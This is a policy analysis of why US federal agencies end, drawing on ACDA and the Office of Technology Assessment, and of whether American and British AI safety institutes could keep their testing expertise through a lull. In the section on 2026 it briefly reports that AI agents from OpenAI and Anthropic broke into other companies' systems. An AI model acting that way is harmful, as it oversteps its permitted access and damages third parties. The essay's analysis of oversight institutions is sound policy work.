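The US government often closes or merges agencies. Almost three in five of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 were gone by the end of 1997. ACDA's abolition was therefore not unusual, although the agency would have looked fairly safe in 1997 judging by the usual warning signs.

### Why two counts disagree

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973, and found that only 27 had disappeared, about 15 percent of the 1923 agencies. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards had been terminated by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

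Most of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman looked at only two years, half a century apart, so an agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1945 never entered his data. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that more than half lasted no longer than 12 years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those may be less durable.

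The result also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff stayed on, but not if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger body. Boin and colleagues counted every merger.

| Study | Agencies | Endings | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments in 1923 | 15 percent by 1973 | About 0.3 percent |
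| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | 47 by 2007 | About 2.5 percent |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 by 1997 | About 4 percent |

(The last column is a simple average worked out from each study's totals. The real risk varies with an agency's age.)

At 4 percent a year, an agency has about a one in three chance of ending within a decade. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and was surprised to find the highest average rate in the American federal government, ahead of private companies. Frequent government reorganisations may explain some of this, since the work usually continues elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department.

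ACDA should appear in Lewis's data as a surviving agency, because his count stops in December 1997, eight months after the White House announced the merger and 15 months before the agency closed.

### What predicts an ending

Lewis estimated how conditions change an agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67 percent higher under a president whose party did not hold the White House when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it. War raised the rate about two and a half times, as presidents reorganized the government to fight.

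Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The size of an agency's budget made little difference.

Boin and colleagues found a less clear pattern among Roosevelt's agencies. Those created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors. Agencies outside any larger department were more likely to be closed in about their first five and a half years, but less likely after that. Even a fixed expiry date had no clear effect, since some agencies outlived theirs.

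*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of closure also depends on an agency's age, peaking about five years after its creation. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough of its work to judge it.

### How the predictors fit ACDA

On these measures, ACDA was well protected. A statute had established it as an independent agency, and it was 35 years old when Clinton agreed to abolish it. A Democratic president and Congress had created it, and a Democrat was in the White House again.

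By Lewis's estimates, if a Republican had won the 1996 election, ACDA's yearly risk of closure would have been about 4.8 times what it was under Clinton. ACDA would have faced a president from the other party (a coefficient of 0.52) and unified government (0.67), and Republican presidents ended more agencies in general (0.38). Together, these effects multiply the risk by e^(0.52 + 0.67 + 0.38). The figure is rough because Republicans held both the White House and Congress in only two of the 52 years Lewis studied.

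The model failed to predict the agency's closure because it uses party as a proxy for support. Clinton belonged to the party expected to support the agency, but his State Department wanted the merger and he needed a treaty more than he needed the agency. Similarly, a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the Roosevelt agencies that ended. Lewis also did not measure a single committee chairman's power to hold up a treaty.

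ACDA's small budget probably did it little harm in itself, judging by Lewis's results. The lack of voters who depended on it may have mattered more, but neither Lewis nor Boin and colleagues measured that.

In its link to one adversary, ACDA most resembles the relief agencies that Roosevelt created to deal with mass poverty. Boin and colleagues found that those agencies faced a lower risk of closure than other agencies at first, but a higher one after about five years, as the emergency passed. The comparison makes the case for closing ACDA look stronger than it was, because much of the agency's work in the 1990s was on nonproliferation and chemical weapons, which were still concerns after the Soviet Union collapsed.

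Lewis found that agencies created by Democrats were in the most danger when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Even if Clinton had refused the bargain, ACDA would have faced those conditions from 2003 to 2006.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that advised Congress on the likely effects of new technologies. Congress created it in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. Its reports set out options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in 23 years.

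Critics complained that OTA's reports, which often took 18 months or more, came out after Congress had already decided. Some also thought OTA was biased. The sharpest dispute was over Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, which OTA doubted would work. In 1988 Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Republicans had long suspected that OTA served the Democrats, because Democrats had controlled Congress for most of its existence.

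After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they removed funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said other bodies could do the same work. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, whose budget had been about $22 million a year, but did not repeal the law that created it.

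Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed instead to cut 50 of OTA's roughly 190 jobs, reduce its budget to $15 million and move the remaining staff into the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would damage the Research Service, and the transfer did not happen. OTA therefore lost its staff even though it was not legally abolished, whereas most of ACDA's staff were kept on when that agency was abolished.

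#### What Congress lost

Packard had expected the Research Service, GAO and the National Academies to fill the gap. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Academies also usually recommend a course of action, while OTA had compared the options for members. The Research Service was not set up for long technical studies, since most of its work takes hours, days or weeks. Peter Blair, who wrote a book about OTA, thought a reorganisation in 1999 further weakened the Research Service's coverage of science, but the service's managers thought the change had improved their work.

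Other sources of expertise were shrinking. A 2019 study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration found that congressional committees had 38 percent fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981.

#### Attempts at revival

Because the statute survived, Congress could in principle restart OTA with a single appropriation, as it did with the Administrative Conference of the United States. That small body, which advises on how federal agencies make rules and decisions, lost its funding in 1995 and got $1.5 million to reopen in 2009.

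Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) have failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) records proposals in the 2003–2004 Congress to restore its funding. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final law left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about OTA's political baggage and whether its model still suited Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration did not assess a revival in its 2019 study. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that it was hard to overlook 25 years of decisions not to bring the office back.

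GAO partly replaced OTA. In 2002 Congress paid for a trial assessment of the use of fingerprints and similar technology at the border, and by April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments. In 2019, about 25 years after Congress closed OTA, GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 staff. It planned to expand the team to between 100 and 140, nearly as many as OTA had.

GAO's main business is audits, and its new team has other jobs besides technology assessment, such as auditing federal science programmes. The law establishing OTA remained in force after the office lost its staff, but GAO still had no statutory authority for technology assessment in 2020 and relied on instructions in committee reports, according to the Congressional Research Service.

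### Forms of protection

The table compares five things that might protect an agency or its expertise, using examples from OTA and the cases in earlier sections.

| Protection | Where it helped | What it failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Helms could not abolish ACDA without a new law | ACDA's exclusion from meetings; OTA's loss of its whole budget |
| Binding duties | START kept the Pentagon's inspectors in practice after their merger | The end of inspections in Russia after March 2020 |
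| Paying constituency | The Navy needed working warheads, so the laboratories had a reason to ask for money | The loss of the Fogbank process |
| Dispersed sites | The weapons complex had eight main sites in seven states | The loss of about 23 percent of its workforce between 1993 and 1999 |
| Legislative sponsors | Senate Democrats blocked Helms's plan in 1995 | Clinton's bargain in 1997; OTA's closure |

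A statute mainly protects an agency's right to exist, but most agencies also need money from Congress every year. Opponents can block that money more easily than they can get a repeal through both houses and past the president. They may only need to keep the appropriation out of a bill that has to pass anyway. In 1995 Congress refused to fund the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, and it closed within three months. A statute still makes a defunded agency easier to revive if enough members of Congress want to.

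Binding duties work best when someone outside the government can complain. If the United States had stopped hosting Russian inspectors under START, Russia would have objected at once. A duty to send Congress a report is weaker, because Congress can drop the requirement or ignore a late report. But treaty duties end with the treaty, so they are least reliable when relations are bad and arms control skills may soon be needed again.

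Constituencies and dispersed sites protect budgets better than they protect particular skills. The weapons laboratories had both, yet managers still closed the Fogbank plant and let its workers go. Neither Lewis nor Boin and colleagues tested whether dispersed sites protect agencies, so that claim rests on a plausible reading of one example.

An agency's political sponsors can be its strongest protection for a few years, but a single election can remove them. The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was supposed to guarantee it supporters in both parties and both houses of Congress. In 1995 the new House did not formally appoint its six members, so half the board was missing when Congress decided whether to keep the office.

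None of these protections required anyone to keep the experts. ACDA's statute called for a director and listed duties, and START required inspections, but a department could formally meet such requirements with fewer or less experienced people. Congress had also established the chemical and biological weapons office that lost nearly all its working-level federal posts in 2025.

### Four ways an agency can end

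Counts of closed agencies combine endings that leave very different things behind, and they miss some losses altogether.

| Ending | Example | What tends to remain | What tends to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | OTA, Bureau of Mines | Published work, sometimes the statute | Staff and working routines |
| Merger | ACDA, National Biological Service | Most staff and legal duties at first | Separate budget, control over hiring, direct access to leaders |
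| New name and mission | No complete example among the arms control bodies | Staff, offices and budget | Practice in the old work |
| Slow loss of staff | State Department arms control bureaus, 2004–2008 | Name, duties and most posts | Experienced people |

The same campaign can close one agency and merge another. In 1994 Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service moved most of its people and work into the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived. The government could therefore still find those biologists if it later needed them, but it would have had to look outside for the bureau's mining researchers.

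A merger keeps an agency's staff together only until their new managers reorganise them. ACDA's specialists stayed largely together when the State Department absorbed the agency in 1999, but the department broke up many of their offices in 2005.

A new name can be harmless, as it was when the State Department's arms control bureau dropped "verification" from its title but kept the compliance report. Expertise is at risk when the mission changes too, because people can keep their jobs and still fall out of practice. This nearly happened at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which kept its name but moved its research away from verification. Lewis thought he might have counted more endings if he had included agencies whose missions had changed beyond recognition.

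Slow loss is the hardest ending for an agency's supporters to stop, because there is often no vote to fight, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to see. After the State Department merged bureaus in 2005 and 2006, the number of arms control posts hardly changed, but most of the merged bureaus' office directors left. Congress learned the extent of the loss from GAO only in 2009, when the New START talks were already under way.

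## Would a government AI safety institute survive a lull?

The American AI safety institute would probably still exist in name after a lull, but it could easily lose the people who do the testing. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The American institute was not established by statute, has no legal right to examine companies' models and, as of November 2026, has no permanent director. The British institute has several times as much money and better connections inside its government, but it also depends on companies to cooperate and on ministers to keep funding it.

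### The US institute

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute survived the change of president in 2025, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and given a revised mission, as MeriTalk reported. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026).

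Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, lists the institute's responsibilities as testing American and foreign models, managing agreements with AI companies and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. No law requires the institute to do any of this, and nobody in the government or the companies has to act on what it finds.

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress authorised the same sum for ACDA in 1961, when a dollar bought roughly ten times as much. A loan from a federal technology fund raised the institute's fiscal 2026 funding to about $15 million.

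The institute sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. By the time of the agreements, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never seen, according to CAISI's announcement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these agreements replaced earlier ones, which the institute and the companies had renegotiated to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

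The institute's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, and publication had not resumed by 8 November, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

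The institute also had little influence on the year's biggest decision about a model, the Commerce Department's imposition of export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. According to Transformer, the test results hardly affected the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. Similarly, ACDA kept its experts under Clinton but was absent from the important meetings.

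#### The move towards the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials, none of them from the institute. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That would put the report around the start of February 2027.

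Eight days after that announcement, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to work for Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hope the institute will gain prominence and perhaps money.

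Both could happen while this president is interested. But White House staff change with every president, so the move would shift some of the institute's most experienced people from a career agency to one of the least permanent parts of the government.

### The UK institute

Britain also founded its institute in 2023, and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own and no regulatory powers. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, but leaves out the American institute's loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

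The money seems to produce results. The technical documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that British testers had found and none that the American institute had found. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the American institute does some of its work in classified settings.

British testers also have better access to the people who make decisions. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. But these links depend on particular people, and a new prime minister could choose a different adviser.

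### Why 2026 is not a lull

Concern about AI was high and rising in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of the voters in an exit poll after the November elections said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month.

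A lull could come about in two ways. AI progress could stall, so that each new model can do little more than the last. Or progress could continue while people stop worrying, perhaps after several years without a serious accident.

### How the institutes compare with ACDA

Few writers seem to have asked what ACDA's history implies for AI safety institutes. Those who draw on arms control for AI have mostly studied treaties and international bodies. For example, Mauricio Baker wrote in 2023 about what designers of AI treaties could learn from nuclear verification, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe wrote in 2021 about the failed attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Both works address how countries might reach and check an agreement on AI, which is a different problem from keeping a national staff of experts together.

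| Feature | ACDA | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1961 Act | None; a bill is pending | None |
| Independence | Separate agency with its own budget | Unit of NIST, inside the Commerce Department | Unit of a government department |
| Access to the head of government | Director's legal right | Informal, through White House offices | A senior official also advises the prime minister |
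| Binding duties | Reports to Congress, support for negotiations | None | None |
| Outside constituency | Advocacy groups and a few members of Congress | AI companies, federal agencies, a few members of Congress | AI companies, security agencies |
| Main rival employers | Other departments | AI companies | AI companies |

ACDA had a stronger legal position than the American AI safety institute, and Clinton still agreed to abolish the agency. The institute has no statute and would be easier to close, because a commerce secretary could probably do it without a new law.

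The institute's place in the Commerce Department creates the conflict that Kennedy wanted to avoid when he kept ACDA out of the State Department. Transformer points out that a department whose purpose is economic growth may not share the institute's safety priorities. If testers found a dangerous ability in a popular American model, their department would have a reason to play it down.

The institutes have more useful supporters than ACDA had. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. Companies benefit from having one office in the government that understands their models, and a favourable government test result may reassure their customers. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the institute also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government,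 evaluate the AI tools on a platform that federal agencies share. Agencies that rely on this work might complain if it stopped.

Companies might lose interest in government testing during a lull, since a test is worth less to them when nobody is worried. Federal agencies would still need help choosing AI tools, but mainly with judging their reliability and ordinary security. An institute that survived by doing this work could lose the expertise to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

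ACDA lost staff mostly to other parts of the government, where many continued to work on arms control. But testers at an AI safety institute can leave for companies that pay far more, where they may work on making models more capable instead of checking whether they are safe.

### Are the institutes more like the inspectors or the weapons laboratories?

The Pentagon's inspectors and the weapons laboratories are closer parallels for the institutes' daily work than ACDA, which mostly advised and negotiated.

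AI testers' technical work most resembles that of the laboratories' scientists. Both groups have to judge how a complicated system will behave in conditions they cannot fully reproduce, weapons designers using simulations and AI testers using artificial tasks. Both also need tacit knowledge. An AI tester must be able to tell, for example, whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. A test may also work because of a detail nobody knew mattered, as the old Fogbank process did.

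The inspectors are a better guide than the weapons laboratories to whether the institutes would survive a lull, because inspectors and institutes both depend on others for something to examine. The laboratories always have ageing warheads to maintain, but the institutes own no models that would need similar care.

But AI testers, unlike inspectors working under a treaty, have no right of entry and no agreed standard that a model must meet. A company could probably end its testing agreement without breaking any law.

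AI testers have one advantage over arms inspectors. Anyone can test a model after its release, and the American institute already tests foreign ones. If companies stopped sharing unreleased models, testers could stay in practice on public ones, whereas American inspectors could not visit a Russian missile base without Russia's consent. But the testers would lose the early warning that comes from testing before release. They would also lose access to versions without safeguards, except where a developer publishes the model itself for anyone to modify.

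### Where the comparison fails

AI skills go out of date much faster than arms control skills. Gottemoeller could still use what she had learned on the START delegation when she returned to negotiating 19 years later. Questions written to test a chatbot in 2023 are of little use for testing an agent that works alone for hours. The American institute started its programme on standards for AI agents only in February 2026, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

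The danger of a lull would therefore depend on its cause. If AI progress stalled, old tests and experience would stay useful for longer, and an institute could shrink for a few years without falling far behind. If concern faded while progress continued, the institute could keep all its staff and still become obsolete because it could not afford to keep up with new models. This second kind of lull would be more dangerous and harder to detect from staffing levels.

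Fast change also makes recovery quicker. The earlier model of an arms control office assumed eight years of training, which would be far too long for most AI testers. A good machine learning researcher could probably do useful work within months, although running classified tests and winning companies' trust would take longer.

Companies and universities also hold much of the expertise, so it could survive outside government. People already move between them and the government. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. AI companies could supply recruits, as research institutes did for ACDA under Carter, but on a larger scale.

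There are two reasons not to rely on this. Companies might cut their safety teams in a lull, because politicians and customers would no longer be asking for the work. A president can also refuse to hire the people who are available. Burns came from industry with the right skills, but the White House removed him within a week, partly because of his previous employer.

ACDA declined as the Soviet threat receded, whereas the American institute has lost its director, its publications and its original mission while concern about AI was growing. A lull may therefore not be the greatest danger to the institute. A government can be very interested in AI and still not want independent test results, especially if it sees the technology mainly as a contest with China.

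Relations with foreign officials are among the slowest things to rebuild in arms control, but the institutes have less to lose here because there is no international agreement on AI for them to verify. That may change. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on testing and verification methods. If that work led to an agreement, governments would need negotiators and inspectors as well as testers, and ACDA's experience would apply more directly.

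### Preparing for a lull, and what it would cost

#### A statute

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish the American institute in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June with cosponsors from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. By mid-September it had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte then hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

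The text Obernolte's office drafted in June would give the institute some of what ACDA had. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. On paper, that is a better route than the under secretary of state has had since ACDA closed. The commerce secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the institute's budget and any shortage of skilled staff, which would help outsiders notice if the institute was slowly losing people.

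But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft does not protect the director from dismissal, so it would not have saved Burns. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The institute would gain no power to regulate, and no government could use information a company gave the institute to regulate that company's related activities.

The bill's most serious weakness in a lull is that the section would expire five years after becoming law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031 unless Congress renewed it, and in a lull few members would have a reason to do so. A sunset clause makes sense for a young institution in a fast-moving field because it forces Congress to reconsider the design, but requiring an outside review after five years would do the same without closing the institute by default.

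A statute would also make the institute harder to improve, because once Congress fixes its place in NIST, moving it will take another law. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department. The Energy Department has supercomputers and the weapons laboratories. The State Department has diplomatic expertise, but its treatment of ACDA's specialists is a reason for caution. The draft only allows the commerce secretary to study a move within the Commerce Department or the creation of a separate agency there.

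A statute would not guarantee money either. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide it each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. An earlier, broader draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop.

#### Required evaluations

A legal duty to test certain models would probably protect the institute's skills better than a statute alone. The institute would have work every year, whatever the public mood, and a company waiting for its results would notice if the testers fell behind. START gave the Pentagon's inspectors this kind of steady work.

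The broader draft went partway. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire a licensed outside auditor, and the institute would have decided which auditors qualified. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

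If the institute licensed auditors, it would have steady work, but the auditors would get most of the practice at testing models. After ten years, the institute might be good at checking applications but poor at testing models. Congress could avoid this by requiring the institute's staff to repeat a sample of the audits.

The auditors' independence is another problem. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that companies either evaluate their own systems or choose the outsiders who do. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. This could keep private testers in business through a lull, but only if the clearinghouse's own funding did not depend on public concern.

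Required tests would also cost companies money and might delay releases. They could make companies less open, since a company that shares extra information voluntarily may not want to hand it to a regulator. Rules written for today's models might require years of pointless testing after the technology had changed. The law would need to let the institute update its tests without going back to Congress. The June draft does this by letting the director define which systems it covers.

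#### Archived tests and records

Keeping good records is the cheapest of these measures. The institute could store each test with the instructions and tools it gave the model, the full results, and the reasons for its conclusions. ACDA's scattered files and the Fogbank restart both suggest that people most often fail to record the reasons. Now that the institute has stopped publishing, its internal files may be the only full account of its recent work.

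The institute should also keep some old models, because a later tester who gets a different result will want to know whether the model or the method changed. This is harder, since the models belong to companies, which may retire them and would worry about theft. Saved tests have to stay secret, or developers could train models on the answers. The institute would need secure storage and someone to manage it. Much of the technical material might be useless within a few years, but the records of how testers made decisions would probably stay useful the longest.

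#### A reserve of outside experts

The Chiles Commission's proposed reserve of former weapons workers could suit AI better than it suited nuclear weapons, because so many qualified people work outside the government. Members would keep their security clearances, join an exercise each year and agree to help in an emergency. The American institute already brings in evaluators from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the new House caucus plans to call on its members' contacts in industry and intelligence after an AI incident. But neither is a formal reserve of outside specialists.

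The main drawback of a reserve is that many of the best candidates would have a conflict of interest. They work for the companies whose models they would have to test, and they could not fairly judge their employer or its competitors. University researchers and retired staff would be safer choices, though fewer of them would know the latest systems. A reserve could also give politicians an excuse to cut the permanent staff, leaving nobody to train the reservists or decide when to call them.

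#### A core staff kept in practice

The institute would therefore need a small permanent team that keeps testing new models throughout a lull. If each tester cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), 30 testers would cost $9 million a year, slightly less than the institute's 2026 appropriation. A team of that size could not examine every important model, but it could keep its methods current and train newcomers when interest returned.

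Pay would be a problem. The June draft would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 experts outside the normal federal scales, with salaries no higher than the vice president's. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 and then withdrew the idea because nobody yet knew the right number. Paying a few experts more could make their colleagues resentful, and it would still not match what the companies offer.

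The team would also be an obvious target for cuts, because during a successful lull it would spend years reporting that it had found nothing alarming. Doing useful routine work for other agencies would make its budget easier to defend, but its managers would need to reserve enough time to look for dangerous abilities that nobody was asking about.
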